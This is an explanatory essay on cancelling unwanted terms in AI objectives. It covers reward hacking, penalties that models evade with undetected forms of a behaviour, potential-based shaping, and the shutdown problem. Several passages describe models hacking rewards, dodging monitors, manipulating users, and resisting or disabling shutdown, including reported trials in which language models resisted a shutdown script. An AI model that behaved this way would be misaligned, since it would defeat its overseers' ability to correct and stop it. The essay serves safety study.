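# Can an unwanted term in an AI's objective be cancelled by adding an offsetting one?

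## What it means to cancel a term in an objective

In machine learning, an objective is the quantity that developers train or build a system to maximize. It is usually a sum of terms, each multiplied by a weight that sets how much the term counts relative to the others. A delivery robot's objective might add points for each parcel it drops off, subtract a few for the energy it uses and subtract many for collisions.

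Sometimes a term in an AI's objective turns out to reward something its designers do not want. They can remove the term, but often they keep it and add another that offsets it, because the unwanted term may be mixed up with a signal they need or they may not know how to isolate it. Under some conditions, adding the offsetting term has the same effect as removing the original. Otherwise, it may only reduce the unwanted behaviour or move it somewhere harder to see.

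### Rewards, policies and proxies

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a program or a person scores the result with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the system chooses what to do. A language model's policy is the probabilities it gives to the possible next words. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that earns positive reward as it brings a mug closer to the sink and negative reward if it breaks the mug. The negative reward is a penalty, which lowers the objective but can be offset by enough reward elsewhere. A constraint is stricter because it sets a limit, such as one breakage in a thousand trips, and a policy that exceeds the limit does not count as a solution however well it scores.

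A program can seldom score what the designers want, the true reward, directly, so they train on a measurable substitute, the proxy reward. In the dungeon game NetHack, for example, the aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Agents succeed so rarely that they can't learn from a reward for success alone, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score instead. Dharna and colleagues recount that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy reward without doing what the designers want. The term that gave points for killing monsters provided a useful signal for learning, but it also rewarded this unwanted behavior.

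Sometimes an unwanted term enters an objective without anyone writing it in. Developers of language models often train a reward model, a second model that learns from human or AI judgements to score answers. If the raters favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score those answers higher. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user voiced a wrong belief. For each question, they scored 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers earned a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

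Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Suppose a homeowner values three clean rooms equally but rewards a robot only for cleaning the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, the proxy reward rises from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can include random choices, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This standard is demanding because a single harmful change of policy makes a proxy hackable, even if training is unlikely to find it.

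### The algebra of an offset

Write the proxy reward for any answer or action as

R = V + bB

where V is the part the designers want, B is the unwanted part and b is its weight. The designers add an offset, −cP, where P is a penalty and c its weight. The system now maximises

V + bB − cP.

If P equals B for every answer the system could give, and c equals b, the last two terms vanish and V remains. This is exact cancellation, and the best policy is the one that removal would have produced. (Potential-based shaping, a recipe for extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged, rests on a similar guarantee.)

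Penalties are measurements, though, and measurements err. Put P = B + e, where e is the penalty's error, and the objective becomes

V + (b − c)B − ce.

The middle term comes from a badly chosen weight. If c is too small, some of the bad incentive remains; if it is too large, the system is rewarded for avoiding B even where that lowers quality. Setting c = b removes the term and leaves V − ce, so the penalty's own error is now part of the objective. An answer scores higher whenever e is negative, meaning that the penalty registers less of B than is there. Training searches among answers and keeps those that score best, including those that score best by mistake, so these errors don't average out as they might in an ordinary survey. A larger c also increases their effect on the score.

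Shapira and colleagues propose a remedy that subtracts λA from the reward, where A records whether an answer endorses the user's false belief. They derive the smallest λ that keeps endorsement from rising above its rate in the base model, meaning the model before this stage of training. That λ varies with the prompt and the strength of the optimisation. They also warn that any practical detector of agreement will be noisy, and that optimising against it risks exploiting its systematic errors.

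In principle, an exact offset always exists, because the true reward equals the proxy plus some correction. The correction is hard to find. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start from this observation in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They learn the correction from human choices between the trained policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, then retrain and repeat. Corrections at only a few points may be enough, which is an argument for repairing a reward rather than discarding it.

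Removal avoids the measurement problem, and designers can sometimes achieve it by closing the opportunity that the bad term rewards instead of editing the reward. In one StarCraft II experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, agents learned to run out of the zone where they had control, and the game's built-in program then took over and fought well for them. The researchers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in program no longer stepped in, rather than penalising the handover.

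### Three answers to one question

Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways, and the weights b and c both equal 1. The honest answer has V = 5 and no padding. The padded answer has V = 3 and B = 4. The disguised answer has as much padding as the padded one, but in a form the penalty misses, and disguising it lowers the quality to V = 2.

| Answer | V | B | Score with no penalty | P | Score with the penalty | Score with B removed |
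|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | **5** |
| Padded | 3 | 4 | **7** | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Disguised | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | **6** | 2 |

With no penalty, the padded answer scores highest. The penalty lowers its score to 3, so the disguised answer scores highest instead. V then falls from 3 to 2, which is a worse result, even though the designers' padding detector reads zero. Raising c cannot help, because the disguised answer incurs no penalty at any weight. If B is removed, the honest answer scores highest.

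An imperfect penalty can still work, however. If this one had detected even half of the disguised padding (P = 2), the disguised answer would have scored 4 and lost to the honest one. A penalty fails when an answer can gain more from the remaining error than it loses in quality by exploiting it.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a training experiment very close to the case in the table. A small language model answered simple questions, such as the colour of a banana. A correct answer received a reward of 1.0. On questions about colour, the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" each added 0.1, and this bonus was the bad term. A monitor detected every one of these words except "indeed". When the researchers penalised the answers it flagged, the model came to say "indeed" consistently. Across six toy tasks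 of this kind, penalties nearly eliminated the detectable forms of the behaviour but left high rates of the undetectable ones. The results show that the mechanism is real, but the researchers picked tasks in which penalties fail this way and did not measure how common such failures are in practice.

The usual first response is to re-tune the weights of the reward's components. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, argues that if the components are awarded independently, re-tuning only moves the hack elsewhere. In its example, the agent's total reward kept rising as it collected points for secondary behaviours, even though its accuracy fell. The guide fixes this by changing the form of the reward so that secondary points count only when the answer is correct.

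### A fixed weight or an adjustable one

A penalty with a fixed weight puts a price on the unwanted behaviour. How much of the behaviour remains at that price depends on how much reward it brings, which designers rarely know beforehand. A constraint works from the other end. The designers state the limit, and the training algorithm looks for the weight that meets it. That adjustable weight is called a Lagrange multiplier. In the simplest version, the algorithm measures the behaviour after each step and updates the multiplier λ by the rule

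new λ = max(0, λ + η(g − ε))

where g is the measured amount, ε is the limit and η is a step size. While the behaviour exceeds the limit the multiplier climbs, and when there is room to spare it falls.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, compare fixed penalty weights with a multiplier on a classifier that must give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54 per cent or below, and the six largest pushed it to 75 per cent or more. With a multiplier, 15 of 20 step sizes hit the target with 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 74 per cent for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer sweep might have found a suitable fixed weight. For some other problems, no suitable fixed weight exists. When the task is to minimise cos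 x while keeping sin x under a limit, for example, every fixed weight puts x at one end of its range, but the solution lies in between. They advise using constraints for requirements that nobody may trade away and penalties for preferences.

All of this concerns c and does nothing about e. Suppose the designers of the padding example replace their penalty with the constraint P ≤ 0. The multiplier rises from zero while the padded answer scores highest. Just past 0.25, the padded answer's score drops below 6 and the policy switches to the disguised answer. P is then zero, so the multiplier stops rising. The policy now satisfies the constraint, with V at 2. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) makes the general point that an agent can respect every safety constraint and still hack a reward that fails to capture the true aim.

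### The incentive and the habit

The discussion so far has been about incentives, meaning which answer an objective favours. A trained model also has tendencies stored in its parameters from earlier training, and these can remain after the incentive that produced them is gone.

A thought experiment in the forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* illustrates the difference between an incentive and the tendency it trains. A small network chooses between left and right, and learns to choose left because left earns a reward of 1. If someone swaps the rewards after training stops, the network still chooses left, because the reward no longer affects it. The learned tendency may also not match the original incentive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known game-playing agent that was rewarded for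 collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues more generally that reward strengthens particular habits of computation in an agent and is generally not what the agent goes on to pursue.

Deleting a bad term removes the reward for padding but leaves a model that already pads. Further training on V alone would favour the honest answer, provided the model sometimes tries one, so that there is something to reinforce. An offset added late can teach the model to hold the behaviour back only in situations where the penalty applies. Masking means that the behaviour disappears where someone measures it while the incentive or the learned tendency remains.

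### Three questions to ask of a case

Designers can cancel an unwanted term only if they know about it and can measure it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to reply as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model built on psychologists' preferences. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 per cent, a danger no one would have listed in advance.

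An offset may match the unwanted term on the model's current answers but fail on those it produces after another thousand training steps. Baldo and colleagues therefore updated the offset during training. Every five steps, a second language model read 32 recent replies and could write a new penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to favour. The "Okay" openings spread as before until a penalty targeted them. By the end, replies showed fewer than two of the listed habits on average, compared with more than four without penalties, and the model scored 3.84 instead of 3.39 on an outside counselling benchmark. The most common habits persisted at low rates. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports less success in simulations where rule-makers closed loopholes one at a time. New loopholes were still accumulating after 100 rounds, because many patches blocked the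 visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism.

Correcting the objective may be enough if no model has been trained on the bad term yet. Once a model has been trained on it, the designers also have to deal with the habit the model learned, and a corrected objective is not evidence that the habit is gone.

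## A simulated bicycle that rode in circles: an exact cancellation

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. A learner that acts at random hardly ever reaches the goal, so they added a reward for riding towards it. Researchers call this use of intermediate rewards reward shaping.

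In their first experiments, they did not penalize the bicycle for riding away from the goal. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). The bicycle earned reward while riding towards the goal on half of each circle, and received no penalty on the way back. DeepMind (2020) describes a similar result in a boat-racing game, where designers rewarded the boat for hitting green blocks along the track and the best policy was to go in circles.

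### The arithmetic of a loop

Klassen's lecture slides simplify the problem to four positions in a row with the goal at the end. Each move along the row has a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal has a reward of 100. Suppose the designers add 3 to the reward for each move along the row towards the goal. A step back then gives −1 and the step forward again gives 2, so the pair totals 1, and the learner can repeat it forever. If the designers also subtract 3 for each move away, the step back gives −4 and the pair totals −2, exactly as it did before they added the bonus.

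| Trip from the far end of the row | Original reward | With the bonus | With the bonus and the matching charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | **97** | 106 | **106** |
| One step back on the way | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Fifty steps back on the way | −3 | **156** | 6 |

The bonus alone rewards dithering. When the matching penalty is added, every trip scores 9 more than it did with neither term, so the trips keep their original ranking.

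In this small example, any penalty above 1 would make the loops lose reward overall, because moving already reduces reward. But a penalty larger than the bonus causes problems when the rider has to turn away from the goal to get around a wall. When the penalty equals the bonus, the bonuses on the return offset the shaping penalties from the detour.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, prove that the one-sided bonus gives a positive total reward on every closed loop along which the distance to the goal varies. Around such a loop, movement toward the goal equals movement away from it, and the bonus counts only the movement toward it.

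### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned the matching charge into a general recipe. The designers give every state s, meaning a full description of the learner's situation, a number Φ(s) called its potential. For the bicycle, this could be minus the distance to the goal. For each move from a state s to a state s′ they then add

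F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step the learner waits for it. The theorem is that adding F never changes which policies are best, whatever numbers the designers choose for Φ and however the environment works.

The proof needs only addition. The learner's total for a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ to the power t. The contributions of F to the first three steps are

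- step 0: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- step 1: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- step 2: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first part of each line reappears with a minus sign in the line below, so the two cancel. The sum telescopes, and after T steps all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potentials are bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to zero in an endless run. In a run that ends, the designers remove it by setting the potential of every end state to zero. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the run began. The learner can't influence it, so it shifts every policy's expected total by the same amount.

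This preserves the ranking of all policies, including which are best. So if the original reward is the true one, the shaped reward meets the strict standard for an unhackable proxy in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*.

F needs the γ for its rewards and penalties around a loop to cancel. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the potential rises from 0 to 3 and then falls back to 0. A plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), gives a reward of 3 and then a penalty of 3, but the penalty comes one step later and is discounted to 2.7, so the learner gains 0.3 by looping. With γ included, F gives a reward of 2.7 on the way out and a penalty of 3 on the way back, which is discounted to 2.7, so the learner gains nothing.

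### Which other changes are safe

Ng and colleagues also proved that any added term lacking this form will make a bad policy optimal in some environment, unless the term only rescales the reward. Their proof assumes that the designers know nothing about the environment, so any action might lead from any state to any other.

The reason is easiest to see from a proof in *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) that the terms built from a bounded potential are exactly those whose total is the same on all endless runs from the same start. Any other term gives one run a higher total than another from the same start. Someone can then build an environment that offers a choice between those two runs, with an original reward that is slightly higher for the other one, and the added term will reverse the choice.

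Designers usually know something about the environment. They may know that a robot moves one square at a time, but not where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues show that the converse still holds with this kind of partial knowledge if, whenever a state could lead to two different next states, different actions might lead to each.

Designers who fully know the environment can choose from a wider range of reward changes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out every change that keeps the same optimal policies in one fixed environment, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Broadly, designers may alter the reward as they like as long as the best actions in each state remain best over the long run and all the others remain worse. But to check that condition in general, they must already know the best actions, which leaves little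 use for shaping.

Later researchers have looked for safe forms that are easier to use. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews several. In one, the potential may change during training, as long as the value credited when the learner enters a state equals the value deducted when it leaves. Another, Generalized Reward Matching, is meant for curiosity bonuses, which reward a learner for reaching unfamiliar states. It subtracts every bonus in full before the episode ends.

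Another method, ADOPS, uses the learner's own estimates of future reward to adjust each bonus so that the best actions still rank highest. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, it kept the benefit of curiosity, while earlier corrections did no better than exploration without them. However, the correction now depends on estimates, which can be wrong.

Rewards that designers write freely have no such protection, a point *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes about rewards written by language models. An agent can't collect a one-time milestone bonus repeatedly, but the bonus can still change which route scores best.

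### A change in the starting values

If F leaves the best policies alone, it must help in some other way. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found out how for algorithms that keep a table of Q-values. The entry Q(s, a) is an estimate of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each move, with reward r, the algorithm Q-learning shifts the entry by a fraction of the error

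r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over the actions available in s′.

Wiewiora compares two learners. One receives F on top of the ordinary reward. The other never receives F, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. The first learner's error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a).

The second learner's entries are larger by Φ, so its error is

r + γ(max Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)) − (Q(s, a) + Φ(s)).

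These are the same expression. Given the same experience, both learners make the same updates, and their Q-values always differ by exactly Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it does not change which action has the highest value. The two learners therefore choose actions with the same probabilities under any rule that depends only on differences between Q-values, as nearly all common rules do. The result also holds for Sarsa, which Randløv and Alstrøm used for the bicycle.

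A potential is thus a first guess at how good each state is, which experience gradually overwrites. A perfect guess would leave almost nothing to learn, but a poor one can greatly delay learning. Wiewiora points to earlier work in which learners that started with estimates below the true values could take time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily, even though it does not change the optimum.

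### How far the guarantee holds in practice

Modern systems mostly use neural networks instead of tables, and their training stops long before anyone can be sure they have found the best policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how much of the guarantee holds under those conditions. Their agents, which could see only nearby squares, had to cross a small grid through a single gap in a wall or, in a harder version, in a strip of deadly lava.

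None of the 20 runs with a one-sided bonus learned the task. The trained agents looped in almost every episode, as the bicycle had. When the researchers put the same straight-line distance into potential form, the looping stopped, and agents ended with average success of 97 per cent on the wall task and 61 per cent on the lava task. But they did not learn clearly faster than agents trained without shaping. On the lava task, a potential based on the shortest walkable path did help, raising average success to 93 per cent.

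The potential also had a side effect that the theorem does not rule out. During the first 500,000 training steps, 53 per cent of episodes with the straight-line potential ended in the lava, compared with 23 per cent without shaping. The potentials were negative everywhere except at end states, including lava, where the rule requires them to be zero. Halfway along the path, the shaping reward was about 0.5 for a step into the lava and about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, the shaping total is the same whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying never becomes the best policy. But an agent that has not yet found the goal still encounters the immediate reward for entering the lava first.

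Some failures remain unexplained. When the researchers narrowed the agents' view, three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops on the easier wall task and never learned it, while every run without shaping learned it. They suspected a small reward that this potential adds at every step, even when the agent stands still. When they reversed the sign of this reward, two of ten runs still failed.

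A robot with many joints is a harder test than a grid. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run, with extra rewards for an upright torso, a chosen body height and well-placed joints. The ordinary version rewarded the robot at every moment for holding a good posture, while the potential-based version rewarded it only for improving its posture and penalized it when its posture got worse.

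Potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally, but it was less sensitive to the exact weights of the extra rewards. The researchers varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. At high weights, robots trained with ordinary shaping ran worse because they were collecting the posture reward, while those trained with potential-based shaping changed far less. With the tuned weights and a target height of 0.60 metres, robots with ordinary shaping ran at an average height of 0.596 metres and those with potential-based shaping at 0.639, which suggests that the potential-based reward influenced the final behaviour less.

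Even here the cancellation was not quite exact. Jeon and colleagues found that the discount inside F made training unstable, so they set it to 1 there and kept 0.99 in the rest of the algorithm. By the formula for F, this adds 0.01Φ(s′) to the reward at each step, which amounts to ordinary shaping at a hundredth of the weight. They accept that this technically gives up the guarantee. Robots trained without shaping also tended to learn an odd gait with the legs turned inward, which both kinds of shaping corrected. Although an exact potential-based term can't change the best policy, it can affect which policy the robot learns when training stops short of the best one.

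### What made the cancellation possible

In a simulator, the designers can read the bicycle's position at any moment, and they wrote the bonus. They can therefore compute a penalty that equals the bonus on every loop, including loops the learner has not yet tried. In V + bB − cP, the penalty's error e is zero everywhere, so the learner will find nothing to exploit with more training.

The theorem also applies when the original reward is faulty, so adding a potential-based term would not correct it. If the designers had kept the one-sided bonus and added an unrelated potential-based term, the bicycle's best policy would still have been to circle. The penalty for riding away works because it and the bonus together form a difference of potentials. To write that penalty, the designers had to know exactly what the bonus rewarded.

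The recipe also doesn't carry over to an unwanted preference among finished answers, such as the reward for padding in the earlier example. For a language model answering a question, s₀ is the question and every complete answer is an end state with a potential of zero. F therefore adds the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to every answer's score, however finely the designers divide the writing into steps. It can't lower the score of a padded answer relative to an honest one. To do that, the designers have to measure the padding itself and penalize it.

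## A shutdown button: paying an agent to be indifferent

The bicycle's designers wrote the bad term themselves, but an incentive to resist shutdown can arise without such a term. Suppose a company builds an agent whose objective counts only paperclips. Once someone switches the agent off, it makes no more paperclips. If it can foresee this and has a way to disable the off switch, plans that include disabling the switch will score higher than plans that don't. The objective has no survival term for the company to delete. Most other goals would create the same incentive.

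The evidence from real models is mixed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that the next request for a problem would run a script that shut them down. Three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2 per cent or less for the OpenAI models, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions also explained how to shut down. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions.

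In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) examine an offset for agents that do plan around their own shutdown. It cancels what the agent gains by staying on, however the agent might try to obtain that gain. They reject the more obvious offset, a penalty for tampering with the button, for much the same reason that the padding penalty failed. The agent still gains by staying on, so it has reason to search for interference that the penalty's definition misses. They compare the penalty to fitting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns the bread.

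### The size of the payment

Stuart Armstrong had proposed that offset five years earlier, in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagines a person who watches an AI and keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy it if it turns against people. A capable AI would take control of the detonator or the person first. Armstrong proposes changing the AI's objective so that it loses nothing if the explosion happens.

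Let X be a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that sets off the explosives if it comes out as 1. Armstrong leaves the AI's objective u unchanged wherever X comes out as 0. Where X comes out as 1, the new objective is

v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

Here U(E₁) is the average of u over the possible futures that share the same history up to X and have X = 1. U(E₀) is the same average for futures with X = 0. When the AI averages v over the futures with an explosion, u and −U(E₁) cancel, leaving U(E₀). It therefore expects the same score whether or not the explosion happens, and its choices before X do not depend on how likely the explosion is. This works even if the designers don't understand the AI's goals, as long as they can edit its objective.

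Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls the payment θ. It describes an agent with two goals, a normal one that applies while nobody has pressed the shutdown button and a shutdown goal that applies once somebody has. The payment is

θ = (best expected score under the normal goal) − (best expected score under the shutdown goal).

After someone presses the button, the agent receives θ in addition to its score under the shutdown goal. By then θ is a constant, so it doesn't change which action is best, and the agent still shuts down.

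Suppose running is worth 100 to the agent and shutdown is worth 0, so θ should be 100. The programmers will press the button with probability one half. The agent can disable the button or press it itself, and either action lowers its utility by 1.

| What the agent does | No payment | θ = 100 | θ = 90 | θ = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 50 | **100** | 95 | 110 |
| Disables the button | **99** | 99 | **99** | 99 |
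| Presses the button | −1 | 99 | 89 | **119** |

The agent disables the button without the payment, but with a payment of 100 it leaves the button alone, however likely the programmers are to press it. The cancellation is exact, as it was for the bicycle. But if the payment is too small, the agent disables the button, and if it is too large, the agent presses it. Soares and colleagues prove that both failures occur, and point out that an agent unable to reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to make the programmers press it.

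In this example, any payment from 98 to 102 is close enough, because the agent would lose more by tampering than it could gain from such a small error. If it lost only 0.01 by tampering, the payment would have to be within 0.02 of the right value.

The right value also changes with the agent's prospects. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. Running is now worth more, so the old offset is too small. This is why Armstrong's formula sets a separate offset for each history. The bicycle's designers could calculate their penalty from its position, but θ depends on forecasts of everything the agent might achieve. Armstrong doubts that people could do this sorting of possible futures, and warns that leaving it to the AI could be dangerous.

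### An agent that plans as if nobody will press

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They study a simple case in which the agent acts once, learns whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. The agent should shut down after a press, and it should not prevent or cause one. Any machines or successors it builds should also obey the button. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

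The payment secures the first of these requirements, and it ensures that the agent won't accept any cost merely to change the chance of a press. Its other effects follow from a short calculation. Let N(a) be the normal-goal score that the agent expects from a first action a if nobody presses, and S(a) the shutdown-goal score it expects if somebody does. The payment is θ(a) = N(a) − S(a). If nobody presses, the agent gets N(a). If somebody presses, it gets

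S(a) + N(a) − S(a) = N(a).

S(a) has dropped out. The agent therefore chooses its first action exactly as if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

Such an agent has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine one writing the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could include code that halts the machines on shutdown, or leave the code out and save a little time. Suppose the time saved is worth 1 and, under the shutdown goal, runaway machines are a loss of 1,000.

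| Software | N | S | θ = N − S | Score after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines halt on shutdown | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Machines keep running | 101 | −1,000 | 1,101 | **101** |

The offsetting term grows to cover the whole loss. The agent therefore gains 1 by leaving the code out, whether or not anyone presses the button, so it leaves the code out. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do this no matter how small the saving or how large the harm.

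Arbital traces the problem to the minus sign before the shutdown goal in θ, and concludes with the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function" (an objective of this kind). Anything that makes shutdown go worse raises θ, so an agent that can rewrite its own code has no reason to keep its shutdown function. The designers could stop the agent from counting future changes in θ when it plans, but it would then disapprove of the values of θ that its later self will use.

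The other distortion comes from N(a), which averages only over the cases in which nobody presses the button. An agent can raise that average by influencing when the button is pressed. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a fair coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, N is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so N is 10, and the payment gives the agent 10 after tails as well. The agent would therefore give up almost 5 to build the arm, even though the arm doesn't change the odds of the toss.

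The same calculation also favours gambles with longer odds, in which the agent arranges its own shutdown after every result but the best. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself in advance to acting destructively if it had bad luck, so that the programmers would press the button. If the programmers tended to press it after what the agent counts as good news, the agent would have a reason to change that tendency.

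### Calculating the payment later, or not at all

The coin trick works because the agent calculates the payment before the toss. Suppose it instead calculates the payment when the button is pressed, after the coin has landed. After tails, running is worth 0, so shutdown plus the payment is also worth 0. The arm then gives the agent 10 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 5, which is no better than watching. Armstrong's formula already works this way if the coin lands before X, because it compares only futures with the same history.

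Defenders of indifference have recently argued on these grounds that the narrow problem is solved, because designers can switch an agent from one goal to another at any moment without giving it a reason to control the switch. The arithmetic supports them, but the agent still won't prepare for the switch. A delivery robot that its owners might recall to the depot wouldn't add one second to its route to stay nearby, because the offsetting term would make up for the longer trip back. For the same reason, the agent on the building site would still leave out the code.

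A different repair removes the payment. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call it causal indifference and credit it to a 2016 proposal by Jessica Taylor. The agent scores each plan in two imagined worlds. In one, something outside the agent's influence sets the instruction to "continue", and in the other it sets the instruction to "shut down". The plan's value is

(normal-goal score under "continue") + (shutdown-goal score under "shut down").

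On the building site, software that halts the machines scores 100 + 0 = 100 and software that doesn't scores 101 − 1,000 = −899, so the agent includes the code that halts them. The coin trick also fails, because in the "continue" world the outside influence overrides the arm. Heads and tails remain equally likely, so the agent gains nothing from the arm.

The outside influence is essential. Arbital describes a simpler scheme without it, which treats the chance of a press as fixed at 25 per cent. Suppose an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. The agent could commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits, and it would then plan as though the chance of a strike were only 25 per cent.

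Causal indifference has its own problems. Someone has to choose how much weight to give the shutdown world relative to the other, and that weight determines how much of its resources the agent will devote to being ready to shut down. Soares and colleagues had left open how much it should devote, and warned that an agent told to preserve shutdown no matter what might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Arbital also raises the suspicion that an agent ignoring how the button is really connected to other events may end up assigning almost no probability to the world it is actually in.

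Some simple learners need no offsetting term, because their learning rule doesn't create an incentive to avoid interruption. According to Arbital, Laurent Orseau and Armstrong showed this for Q-learning, which judges a state by the best action available next. If someone interrupts the learner by forcing it to do nothing, it may lower its estimate of that action, but its estimate of the state stays the same. Sarsa judges a state by what actually happened next, so it can learn to avoid states in which people interrupt it, although a small change to the algorithm corrects this. These results cover only learners that can't modify themselves.

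### An obedient agent and a manipulated user

Carey and Everitt ask what else people need to stay in charge, besides an agent that doesn't try to control the shutdown instruction. Their main example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. A user is in control only if the chatbot stops when told to and hasn't distorted the user's decision about whether to stop it.

They therefore set three conditions. The agent must obey a request to shut down. The human must be vigilant, which means requesting shutdown whenever they expect to be worse off if the agent continues. And shutdown must always be possible without harm, since otherwise an agent could protect itself by becoming indispensable. Earlier research had shown that indifference removes the agent's incentive to control the instruction, but Carey and Everitt show that indifference is not enough to meet the three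 conditions.

In their counterexample, a human would prefer shutdown half the time. Without manipulation, the human asks for it in exactly those cases, but may fail to ask if the agent manipulates them. Manipulation also raises the score the agent expects while it keeps running. An indifferent agent manipulates the human and then obeys whatever instruction it receives. The human's expected utility is −1/4, where zero is neutral. An agent with causal indifference behaves the same way.

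This agent gains nothing by avoiding the instruction to shut down. It damages the human's judgement as a side effect of behaviour that serves its objective in other ways. For example, a chatbot might flatter its users because flattery keeps them talking, and the flattered users might also be slower to switch it off. The offsetting term doesn't prevent this, because it only makes up for what the agent would lose by shutting down.

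Carey and Everitt also prove that both kinds of indifference work under certain assumptions. The main one is that an indifferent agent leaves the human vigilant, which is false in the counterexample. The version that adds an offsetting term also requires that the agent can still obey no matter what it did earlier, and the agent on the building site can't. Carey and Everitt class a 2020 method by Holtman as an indifference method. They conclude that no existing algorithm makes systems accept correction in all plausible toy examples.

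Carey and Everitt's own algorithm imposes the three conditions as constraints and provably meets them whenever any policy can. But to apply it directly, designers would need to know the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who knew that function could simply build an agent to maximise it.

### An agent that lacks the preference

When θ is exactly 100, running and shutdown are worth the same, so any small improvement to either creates a preference. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) argues that this fragility comes from assuming that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes on a single scale. People often don't rank outcomes this way. Someone might have no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and still have none when the Rome employer offers slightly more money, even though they prefer the better Rome offer to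 the original one. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete.

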